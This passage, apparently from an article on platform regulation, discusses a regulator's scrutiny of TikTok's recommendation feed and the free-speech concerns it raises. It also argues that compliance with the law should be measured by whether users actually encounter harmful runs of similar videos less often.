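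In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they weren't asking the company to remove anything, and a rule that favours users' stated wishes over viewing time doesn't single out any opinion. But they deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, and they want to change how the feed recommends them. If a regulator applied the same reasoning to political videos, it would have to decide which lawful opinions become harmful through repetition. Researchers with access to internal data could help detect such pressure, since a post that a company has ranked lower stays online and its author may never notice the change.

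Others worry that companies can meet the law's formal requirements without telling the public much. A company can file a risk report without measuring any effect, publish a data catalogue too vague to use, and count how many people switch on a safety tool without checking whether it works. The company still pays to comply, but the public learns little. Isola argues that safeguards against rabbit holes should be judged by whether people receive harmful runs of similar videos less often and for less time. TikTok could test this by comparing users who have the safeguard software with users who don't, and a regulator could require it to publish the result.
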